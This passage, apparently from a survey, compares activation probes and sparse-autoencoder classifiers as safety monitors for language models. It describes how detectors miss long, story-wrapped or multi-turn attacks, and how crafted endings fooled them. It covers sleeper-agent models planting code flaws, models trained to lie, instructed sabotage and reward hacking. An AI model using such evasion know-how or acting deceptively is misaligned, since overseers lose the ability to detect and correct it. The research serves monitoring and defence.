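| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated string of characters | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count the words in it, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |

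Because of the last row, a detector can't succeed just by reacting to dangerous words. A request for the number of words in a bomb recipe is harmless, but it contains the same dangerous words as a request for the recipe.

The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and on new examples from the same sources, and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single feature could properly separate even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it was also almost perfect on new examples from the same sources. But it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, although the team had predicted that it would generalize better than the raw probe.

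Smith and colleagues had trained their published SAEs on general text laid out as user prompts, not on real conversations, so the dictionaries might have lacked features that matter in chat. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap to the raw probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about equally well, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the mix made no clear difference. Unsuitable training text therefore explains only about half the gap.

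A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations had an AUROC only 0.002 below the raw probe's on familiar test data. The information lost in reconstruction mattered more on the unfamiliar set, where the AUROC was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the chat-tuned SAE.

Because the raw probe was nearly perfect, this experiment could show whether features did worse, but not whether they could do better. It also covered only one model and one category of harm. It is still strong evidence against the original hope, since the feature classifiers did worse than the probe where they should have had an advantage.

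### Scarce data, wrong labels and other hard conditions

A single task may suit dictionaries badly. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the feature classifiers with five ordinary methods that used raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

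With this many methods and datasets, some feature classifier will beat the ordinary methods on some dataset by luck. The team therefore measured what a developer would gain from having SAEs available. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with feature classifiers included. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, where the arrows are the methods available to the developer.

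When training data was plentiful, the procedure picked a feature classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because validation data is limited, so a method sometimes scores best on it by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help more when a good raw probe is hard to learn. To test this, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. They also built eight test sets that differed from the training data, for instance by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Validation data predicts test performance poorly when labels are wrong or inputs have shifted, so in those cases they compared a feature classifier directly with logistic regression. Features did not improve performance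 on average under any of these conditions, and on the shifted test sets they often did worse than logistic regression. Newer SAE designs did not do significantly better than older ones.

One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, objected that even a perfect dictionary might do worse than a raw probe. The study used the same layer for every task. If the model doesn't represent a property as a feature at that layer, a perfect dictionary won't contain it, but a raw probe can still combine many weakly related signals to detect it. Someone in the discussion agreed in principle but doubted that more layers would change much. The objection matters for judging whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but it matters much less to an operator who wants to catch harmful prompts, because combining weak signals helps with that job.

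### Reading more than the last token

Most of these comparisons used only the activation at the last token, which is a disadvantage if the evidence is spread over a long prompt. Bricken and colleagues had obtained their best results with max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets and found that it raised the share on which the feature classifier won from 2.2% to 19.6%.

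Max-pooling suits features better than raw activations. A feature's highest value roughly measures how strongly a concept appeared anywhere in the prompt, whereas a single entry of an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is uninformative. An attention probe is a fairer comparison. It learns one vector that sets each token's weight and another that scores each token, and it returns the weighted average of the scores. When the team allowed attention probes on raw activations, the feature classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

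In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) judged dictionaries more favourably. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million features, which sets all but the 64 largest features for each token to zero. They tested detectors for harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled features generally did better than probes on the last token's raw activations.

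They also tried skipping the step that sets small features to zero, in case it destroyed useful information. Skipping it made no substantial difference with max-pooling. On film reviews, where the last token probably already summarises the opinion, max-pooled features did worse than a raw probe when training data was scarce. In that setting, features read at the last token without the zeroing step came close to the raw probe.

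Results on unfamiliar data were mixed. Tillman and Mossing trained classifiers for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer across chats and other passages. In two of the four cases, max-pooled features generalised worse than a raw probe that was equally good on familiar data. A third method did better overall. It adds a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and then probes the last token. This takes extra computation, but it needed the fewest labelled examples and never generalised worse than the plain raw probe. Tillman and Mossing recommend it where the extra computation is practical, and feature classifiers where it isn't.

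Tillman and Mossing's main probe on raw activations used only the last token, while their dictionary features were pooled over the whole passage. Given Kantamneni and colleagues' results with attention probes, some of the advantage probably came from the pooling and not from the dictionary. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller text classifier, trained for moderation on other data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

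### A feature classifier in production

The best evidence on the other side comes from a deployed product. Goodfire's 2025 report *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter for personal data in messages to the AI agent of Rakuten, a Japanese company. The filter marks tokens that belong to names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses so that the system can remove them. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train on real users' data, so it needed a detector that learned from synthetic messages and worked on real ones, in English and Japanese.

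The filter runs a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message alongside the model that answers the user, and uses only the smaller model's activations. An SAE expresses those activations in terms of 32,768 features. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labels each token.

Goodfire compared a random forest on SAE features with raw probes and with attention probes, both on raw activations and on features. All methods did well on synthetic messages, but the random forest's performance dropped the least on real ones, and it found the largest share of the personal data. Rakuten deployed the random forest, which Goodfire calls the first known business use of SAEs in a guardrail for language models.

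Many safety monitors face this same shift from synthetic to real data, so the result deserves weight. Goodfire suggests several reasons why it differs from earlier work. The shift may have been larger, the dictionary was smaller than usual, the task was to label single tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 supports poorly. Goodfire also found that features did not beat raw probes on English text alone when the labels were correct and the test data was familiar, which fits the last explanation. The notes to a podcast with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, even list personal data among the tasks where features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

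Goodfire sells such tools and ran the comparison itself. The comparison also included a text classifier that Goodfire made by further training DeBERTa, a small language model, on the same task. This classifier did as well as the features at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and better when an overlap of half the tokens counted as a match. Goodfire argues for the features on the grounds that an operator who already runs the smaller model they come from can add further detectors at almost no cost. It also found that the filter was 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting a large language model with comparable accuracy. Both points also apply to raw probes.

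The Rakuten case shows that a feature classifier can be good enough for production and beat raw probes on a real task. But Goodfire trained the dictionary for the project, on English and Japanese text, and then trained a classifier on its features, so the case is stronger evidence for the technique than for reusing a dictionary built to study a model.

### Results from 2026

Later comparisons have given more mixed results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested detectors of malicious prompts on 17 datasets, each time training on 16 and testing on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw probe's AUROC was 0.912 and the feature classifier's was 0.838. The raw probe read the last layer rather than the dictionary's layer, but that hardly explains the gap, because a raw probe at the dictionary's layer was about as accurate. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the feature classifier did better,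 with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the raw probe.

Even the Llama result varies by dataset. The feature classifier was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 datasets but much less accurate on a few others, especially a large set of texts with planted instructions, where its accuracy was 26% against the raw probe's 63%. That set alone accounts for about five of the seven percentage points by which features trailed in overall accuracy. An operator could not have known in advance which datasets the feature classifier would do badly on, so the averages still favour the raw probe on this model, but they don't support a general rule that features are worse.

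*NeuroFilter* (2026), which develops privacy filters for AI agents, combined SAE features into a single direction, weighting each feature by how much its activity differed between the two classes. The best such detector reached 99.58% accuracy on test data, but probes on raw activations were generally more accurate and avoided the considerable work of training an SAE.

A detector can also rank prompts well but change its decision when the same request is presented differently. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained feature classifiers to recognise harmful prompts on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and fixed their thresholds. They then edited the prompts' punctuation or wording, added irrelevant context, or wrapped the prompts in a different format, without changing the request. AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but 4.2% to 9.5%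 of decisions flipped.

For each prompt and kind of change, Mei and Ma then looked for features that moved in the same direction across several variants. Restoring about 20 such features to their original values inside the classifier corrected about 72% of its errors on the changed prompts. This helps diagnose the errors, which a raw probe wouldn't do as readily, but it requires the original prompt, which an operator facing a disguised request doesn't have. The test also didn't include a raw probe, so the flips don't show that features are less steady than raw activations.

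Most of these studies report AUROC or overall accuracy, not how many harmful cases each detector catches at the same false-positive rate. An operator choosing between a raw probe and a feature classifier would have to measure that on their own traffic.

### Why features fall short

The simplest explanation is that the SAE loses information. DeepMind's probe on reconstructed activations supports this directly, and Tiwari and colleagues found a more extreme case. For one published probe, the reconstruction kept only 26% of the margin by which the probe separated its two classes, and the rest lay in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Deleting 50 relevant features flipped 32.7% of the probe's decisions on reconstructed activations but 2.1% on the original activations.

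The standard measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained, can hide such losses. In many models, a few very large values make one direction account for nearly all the variance in the activations. If that direction has 97% of the variance, an SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but misses a third of the rest still explains 99% of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes SAEs trained on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. The effect is much weaker in Gemma 2 9B, so it is unlikely to explain much of DeepMind's result.

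Lost information can't be the only problem, because sometimes the dictionary contains the information but no single feature captures all of it. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studies a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It measures detection by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For helices, a common protein structure, the best single feature scored 0.73 and a raw probe scored 0.85. For strands, another common structure, the scores were 0.51 and 0.82. But in the same part of the model, a classifier trained on all the features recovered about 97% of the raw probe's score. An operator who sets an alarm on one well-labelled feature would therefore lose far more detection performance than one who trains a classifier on the whole dictionary.

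A feature can also miss cases that its label covers. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, and its label, which came from English examples, did not indicate this.

SAE training can create such gaps even within one language, through an effect called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents break-ins as the direction (1, 0) and lock-picking as (0, 1), and every text about lock-picking is also about break-ins. Its activation on such a text is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds this with both features active at 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the lock-picking feature instead points along (1, 1), it can rebuild the activation alone with an activity of √2, which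 lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary. In that dictionary, the break-ins feature is active on other break-ins but not on lock-picking, although its strongest examples would still lead people to label it "break-ins".

Another possibility is that no small set of features matches the policy category, so even a perfect dictionary would fall short. Smith and colleagues point out that the raw probe transferred well to prompts from other sources, which would be surprising if the category mainly reflected the labellers' judgement.

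A detector built on dictionary features could fail because the dictionary was imperfectly trained or because its features don't match the policy's categories. These causes are hard to separate in a real model, because nobody knows its true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from a known list of features. Every category a detector has to find is on that list, so a mismatch can't cause any failure. Probes on the raw activations still reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Imperfect training of the dictionary is therefore enough to produce a gap. How much a mismatch adds in real models is unknown.

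Feature classifiers can also rely on spurious cues, because a dictionary can represent an irrelevant cue as cleanly as a relevant one and nothing in the classifier's training distinguishes the two. In the bioweapons study, one influential feature was active on instructions about formatting academic papers, which appeared mostly in harmless prompts. Fomin estimated that 28% of the 50 most influential features on Llama, and 44% on Gemma, depended on the presence of particular training datasets. These percentages vary a good deal with the cutoff for calling a feature unreliable.

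But spurious features don't seem to cause most of the errors. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank features by relevance and dropped the ones that looked irrelevant, AUROC on two shifted test sets rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the classifiers had lost through the shift. Removing the 14 unreliable features that Fomin had identified on Llama left AUROC almost unchanged because other features made up for them.

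*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes part of the failure to the encoder, which computes all features in a single pass. In its toy experiments, SAEs failed when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features for each activation separately, recovered the concepts correctly. Raw probes can also fail on such combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions. If real models behave the same way, a better encoder might help feature classifiers in cases where raw probes also fail. However, a separate search for every token would slow a live monitor.

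### Finding faulty data and unknown concepts

Dictionaries have a better record as tools for inspecting a detector's training data. The question marks that Smith and colleagues found in their harmless prompts are one of several examples. In another, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature separated ChatGPT's texts from people's quite well, because ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop and people's in a space. A detector trained on this data could have seemed to recognise AI writing while mostly checking the last character.

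The researchers also examined a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar but disagreed with many of the labels. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted about 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the feature was considerably more accurate than a raw probe trained on the faulty data.

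Ordinary methods could find the same flaws. When the team ran the raw probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, punctuation scored highest, which also exposed the problem. The *Takeaways* post nevertheless says that existing SAE tools made the work considerably easier, and that the raw-probe method would probably miss a spurious cue that was only the second or third most important.

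Bricken and colleagues used such a finding to attack their own detectors. They wrote three endings in the style of the academic formatting instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the raw probe classified nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings based on the raw probe's largest weights were mostly polite thanks, and they fooled the detectors far less often. An operator can therefore use a dictionary to find weaknesses in a raw probe before attackers do. The dictionary can come from a different model. Smith and colleagues note that an SAE for a smaller open model can expose flaws in training data meant for a larger one, because the flaws are in the data.

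Features can also show what a training set lacks. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAEs to find features related to toxic language that a training set doesn't activate, then has a language model write examples that activate them. This raised Qwen 2 7B's toxicity detection score from 51 to 68. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses features both to build a toxicity classifier and to generate safety training data.

Dictionaries can also reveal concepts that nobody has thought to label. In the protein model, features showed a pattern in a family of enzymes that was missing from SwissProt, a standard database of protein annotations. A raw probe could not have found that pattern, because there were no labels to train it on. Once a feature has identified a concept, developers can collect examples and train a probe for it.

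## What happens when a probe meets inputs unlike its training data

Training a probe is usually easy once developers have examples of the concept. The difficulty comes later, when the probe runs on inputs that nobody collected for training. These inputs can differ from the training examples in four ways, illustrated here with a probe trained on short requests for help with break-ins.

| Mismatch | What differs | Example |
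|---|---|---|
| Length and format | The layout of the input and the amount of text around the evidence | The request takes up a few lines in a million tokens of code |
| Kind of traffic | Who is writing, about what and in which words | Locksmiths start using the system and ask about the same tools |
| Artificial or natural behaviour | Whether someone staged the examples | Researchers wrote the training requests, and real burglars write differently |
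| Label and target | What the label records, compared with what the control must catch | Labellers marked every question about lock-picking as harmful, including a novelist's |

A test set often combines several of these mismatches, and its overall error rate doesn't show which one caused the errors. The mismatches need different fixes, so it is useful to separate them.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues designed each test set for the Gemini probes to differ from the training data in a known way. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts.

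| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short ordinary traffic | yes | yes | yes |
| Short security questions that resemble attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmful and harmless | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks and long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks in known jailbreaks, or rewritten by Gemini as part of a story | no | no | yes |

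Even the short, ordinary traffic differed between training and evaluation. The training prompts came from one Google product. The validation and test prompts came from another, with the non-coding prompts used for validation and the coding prompts for testing.

The team made each long prompt by surrounding a short request with related code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the attack came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

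The probes differ mainly in pooling, the rule that combines the token scores into one. In the simplest design, each token's score is s_j = w · x_j, and the probe takes the mean of these scores. In the other designs, a small neural network first turns each activation x_j into a vector y_j, and the token's score is s_j = v · y_j. The pooling rules for a prompt of n tokens are:

mean = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

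attention = (a_1 s_1 + … + a_n s_n) / (a_1 + … + a_n), where a_j = exp(q · y_j)

MultiMax = the largest of s_1, …, s_n

rolling window = the largest value, over all runs of ten neighbouring tokens, of the attention formula applied to those ten tokens alone

The probe learns the vectors q and v during training. The real probes combine several "heads", each with its own q and v, but one head is enough to show the difference.

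Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its mean token score is above 0. An attack consists of 20 consecutive tokens that score +10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 40-token prompt, the mean is (200 − 20) / 40 = 4.5, so the probe flags the prompt. In a 100,000-token prompt, the mean is (200 − 99,980) / 100,000, or about −1.0, so the probe misses the same attack. If the probe instead used the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens, both prompts would score +10 and be flagged.

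Attention pooling reduces this dilution but may not reduce it enough. If each attack token has 50 times the weight of an ordinary token, the short prompt scores 9.8, which is almost the maximum, so training on short prompts does little to increase that weight further. The long prompt still scores −0.9. It would score above 0 only if each attack token had about 500 times the weight of an ordinary one.

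The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same pattern.

| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with twice as many heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| MultiMax on a probe trained with attention pooling | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling window, the design the team selected | 3.03% | 1.23% |
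| Attention, with long prompts in the training data | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness to taking a mean, because false alarms become more likely as a harmless prompt gets longer. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The rolling design averages neighbouring tokens before it takes the maximum, so a single stray high score is usually not enough to cause a false alarm.

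The exact percentages are uncertain because the test set was small. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they contained requests that also occurred in the training data. That left at most 436, and 3.03% of 436 is only about 13 prompts. The gap between 3% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the best designs may not be real.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, so the system had to keep moving them in and out. A better pooling rule worked nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, also produced designs similar to MultiMax. Its final design missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged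 1.72% of the long harmless prompts.

These attacks were easy to pool in that each remained intact in one place. The selected rolling probe missed 26.25% of the attacks that built up over several turns and 42.46% of those that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. With MultiMax as the final pooling step, the same probe missed 22.97% of the rewritten attacks, but its results varied much more between training runs.

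Scoring a conversation by its worst passage can also be wrong for the task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. Mean and attention pooling did better than taking the maximum over 40-token windows. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so taking the maximum discards relevant context.

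### New sources and new wording

Pooling doesn't help when the individual token scores are wrong. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from one of two sets of forbidden questions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

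The team suspected that the probes had learned how harmful prompts are worded. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which fits this explanation. They then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes recognised 83% to 100% as harmless. Alarming words also caused false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

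These probes read only the last token at the last layer. Their harmful training examples were mostly questions and their harmless ones mostly commands, so a probe could probably have learned part of the distinction from grammar. AdvBench consists of commands, which may be why the probes did so badly on it. The DeepMind probe for harmful intent, whose training data also included harmless instructions about harmful texts, still ranked prompts from new sources almost perfectly. A good ranking doesn't guarantee a well-placed threshold, but the result suggests that probes don't have to fail as badly as Wang and colleagues' probes did.

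Tillman and Mossing's method of adding a question before probing can recover some of the loss. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a version that asks the model to classify the input and then restores the stored computation, so the added instruction doesn't affect the reply. They tested this on three open models with 13 collections of prompts, each time leaving one collection out of training.

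The instruction raised AUROC by up to about four percentage points on average, and by around ten on two collections where the Llama probe had been weak. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". Asking the model to classify at all seems to bring harmful prompts from different sources closer together in its activations. The instruction made little difference on Qwen, where the probe was already near its ceiling. Fomin had earlier found a gap of 8 to 16 points between familiar and unseen collections, so a gain of four points would probably close only part of it.

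### Invented examples and real behaviour

Developers rarely have many real examples of the behaviour they fear, so they write or stage some. This can work well if only the text is artificial. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write user messages for them in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple classifier could sort by single words such as "minor". They trained probes on a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, mostly real text such as medical notes and conversations.

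The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across these datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best one caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The labels came from GPT-4o, which rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its ratings. The team dropped examples rated 4 to 7, so the test left out the borderline cases that a deployed monitor would encounter. The probe also still responded to some cues from its training data. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

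It is harder to stage the behaviour of a model. Anthropic made an early attempt with "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), the researchers recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and again after it was answered "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation and used the difference as a probe. With no other training data, the probe separated prompts that would trigger the flaws from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers based the true labels on the model's training, counting coding questions with the cue as dangerous and everything else as safe.

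The team's own checks suggest that the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and in the middle layers the cue was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training, so the signal was real. But the researchers warned that it might be an artefact of how they had implanted the behaviour. A model that came to deceive people without such training might have no direction so easy to find.

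In 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied a probe under conditions a little closer to natural deception. The training data paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to use the activations on a statement to tell which instruction had preceded it. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. In use, the probe averaged its scores over all tokens of a response. It achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in safety tests. The labels came from these staged scenarios, in which prompts gave the model a reason or an instruction to deceive.

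In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later repeated the experiment at UK AISI. They could reproduce a reported recall of 96% at 1% false positives only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the method. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, whereas the method averaged the scores within each response first. When they corrected this, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2%.

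Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried Apollo's method on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. On one set, where the prompts pressed the model to contradict facts it had learned, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The pair of instructions used in training explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. A probe trained on one staged form of deception may therefore be poor at detecting another.

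Cooney and colleagues also tested lies that don't depend on an instruction in the prompt. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked. For example, one version assumed the user was a woman and claimed not to know the user's gender. The team counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false. Some of the models also acted on the hidden belief in new situations, such as translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

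Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked the answers somewhat correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

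Apollo's probe also scored 0.5 when the team instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, so the kind of lie, and not just the training, contributed to the drop. The team's own probe reads the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it has just lied. It scored 0.85 on the instructed model, but had a median of only 0.65 on the trained models. For that probe, the change from instructed to trained behaviour seems to have caused most of the drop.

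Newer probes have done much better with more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that contradicts something earlier in the text. Most of the transcripts are artificial. In many, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. A false denial and a false confession both count as falsehoods, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting earlier misbehaviour.

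The team tested the probes on agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some with a hidden instruction to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps that served the side task. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one collection of tasks and 98.0% on the other.

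This is strong evidence that probes can transfer from artificial conversations to long agent runs. However, the sabotage was instructed, and the team took the thresholds for its recall figures from the test data. In the second collection, the question had to mention a hidden side task explicitly, because a more general question caused too many false alarms in long runs. The probes also did well on several of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained. Across eight models, including one new one, their AUROC was above 90% on five, 81% and 83% on the two with a secret about gender, and 63% on one trained to do badly in maths.

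Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction for reward hacking, then tested it as a probe on realistic agent tasks where nobody had asked the models to reward hack. Across three open models and three sets of tasks, the company counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and the tasks. It reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The web texts that activate the direction most strongly include one about computers built to look fast in speed tests and another about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This makes it less likely that the probe detects only a quirk of the code examples.

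Current agents cheat often enough that researchers can test a probe for cheating on thousands of natural cases. Researchers studying deception mostly don't have natural cases to test on. Goodfire's result is therefore encouraging for monitoring known kinds of cheating, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on staged deception would catch a model with a hidden aim of its own.

### What new data can repair

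Better pooling helps if a probe already gives the right tokens high scores but the other tokens' scores dilute them. A probe that has learned the wrong cue needs different training examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest of the same dataset. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was usually there to learn. Some of these probes may have relied on quirks of their dataset, so the figure is an upper limit on what the right examples could achieve.

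A few examples from deployment can greatly improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues improved performance by adding 32 such examples to their synthetic training data, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model the team had prompted for the task. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. For common traffic, an operator can collect real examples soon after launch and use them to correct the probe.

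More training data helps a probe only if it covers the relevant differences between the training inputs and new ones. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues kept improving up to about 153,000 training transcripts, drawn equally from 28 sources. But when Cooney and colleagues replaced Apollo's training pairs with more varied ones, median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar limit in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in the part based on questions about hazardous knowledge.

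Natarajan and colleagues recommend training separate probes for the kinds of deception that most worry an operator. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe reached 0.721. An operator who doesn't know which kind of deception will occur can't make that choice in advance. For a rare behaviour that nobody has yet seen in real use, there may be no suitable examples.

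### Labels that miss the target

Testing a probe on new data won't reveal a labelling mistake if the new labels repeat it. Suppose labellers mark every question about lock-picking as harmful. A probe that learns this rule will get a perfect score on new prompts labelled by the same people, but it will also flag novelists who ask about lock-picking for a story.

Deception probes are especially prone to failing on inputs unlike their training data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Many test examples, it argues, may show something else. A sleeper agent may respond to its cue by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. A model told to act as a deceptive character may just be playing a role. A prompt can also change what the model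 takes to be true, in which case a false answer is sincere. A probe could separate all of these examples from honest ones and still miss a model that plans to mislead its developers.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to test lie-detection probes, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. The team also had a language model relabel one set of answers given under pressure. Its labels differed from the originals for 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. A probe may score poorly on such a set partly because the labels are wrong, and it may score well because it has learned to detect something other than lying.

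Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny that it had this goal. The model behaved normally with customers on the free tier. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. These scores don't distinguish between two explanations: either the probe fails with free users, or the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal in that setting and the denials are mislabeled.

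Researchers can check a label by changing the situation. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to create a false belief. Researchers can likewise change what a user appears to know and see whether the model changes what it says. They can also ask the model the same question without any pressure to lie, to see whether it can answer correctly. These checks take more work than computing a score, and they become less reliable if a model detects that it is being tested.

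Operators can avoid part of the problem by choosing a target they can observe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect statements that a model has reason to know are false, so they didn't need evidence that the model intended to deceive. The probes aren't meant to catch statements that are true but misleading. If the control only has to stop an agent from copying secret files or disabling a test, developers can label those actions directly, whatever the agent believed.

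## How internal monitors and text classifiers fail differently

A probe that misses a quarter of the attacks of some kind can still be worth running if another monitor catches most of those it misses. A text classifier is the obvious choice for the second monitor because it receives different information about the same conversation, so it fails for different reasons.

### What each monitor reads

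A probe receives only the monitored model's activations, so it depends on how that model interpreted the prompt. A separate text classifier receives the words and has to interpret them itself. Self-assessment, in which a model reports on the safety of a conversation it has just had, produces text but still relies on the monitored model's interpretation.

| | Probe | Separate text classifier | Self-assessment |
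|---|---|---|---|
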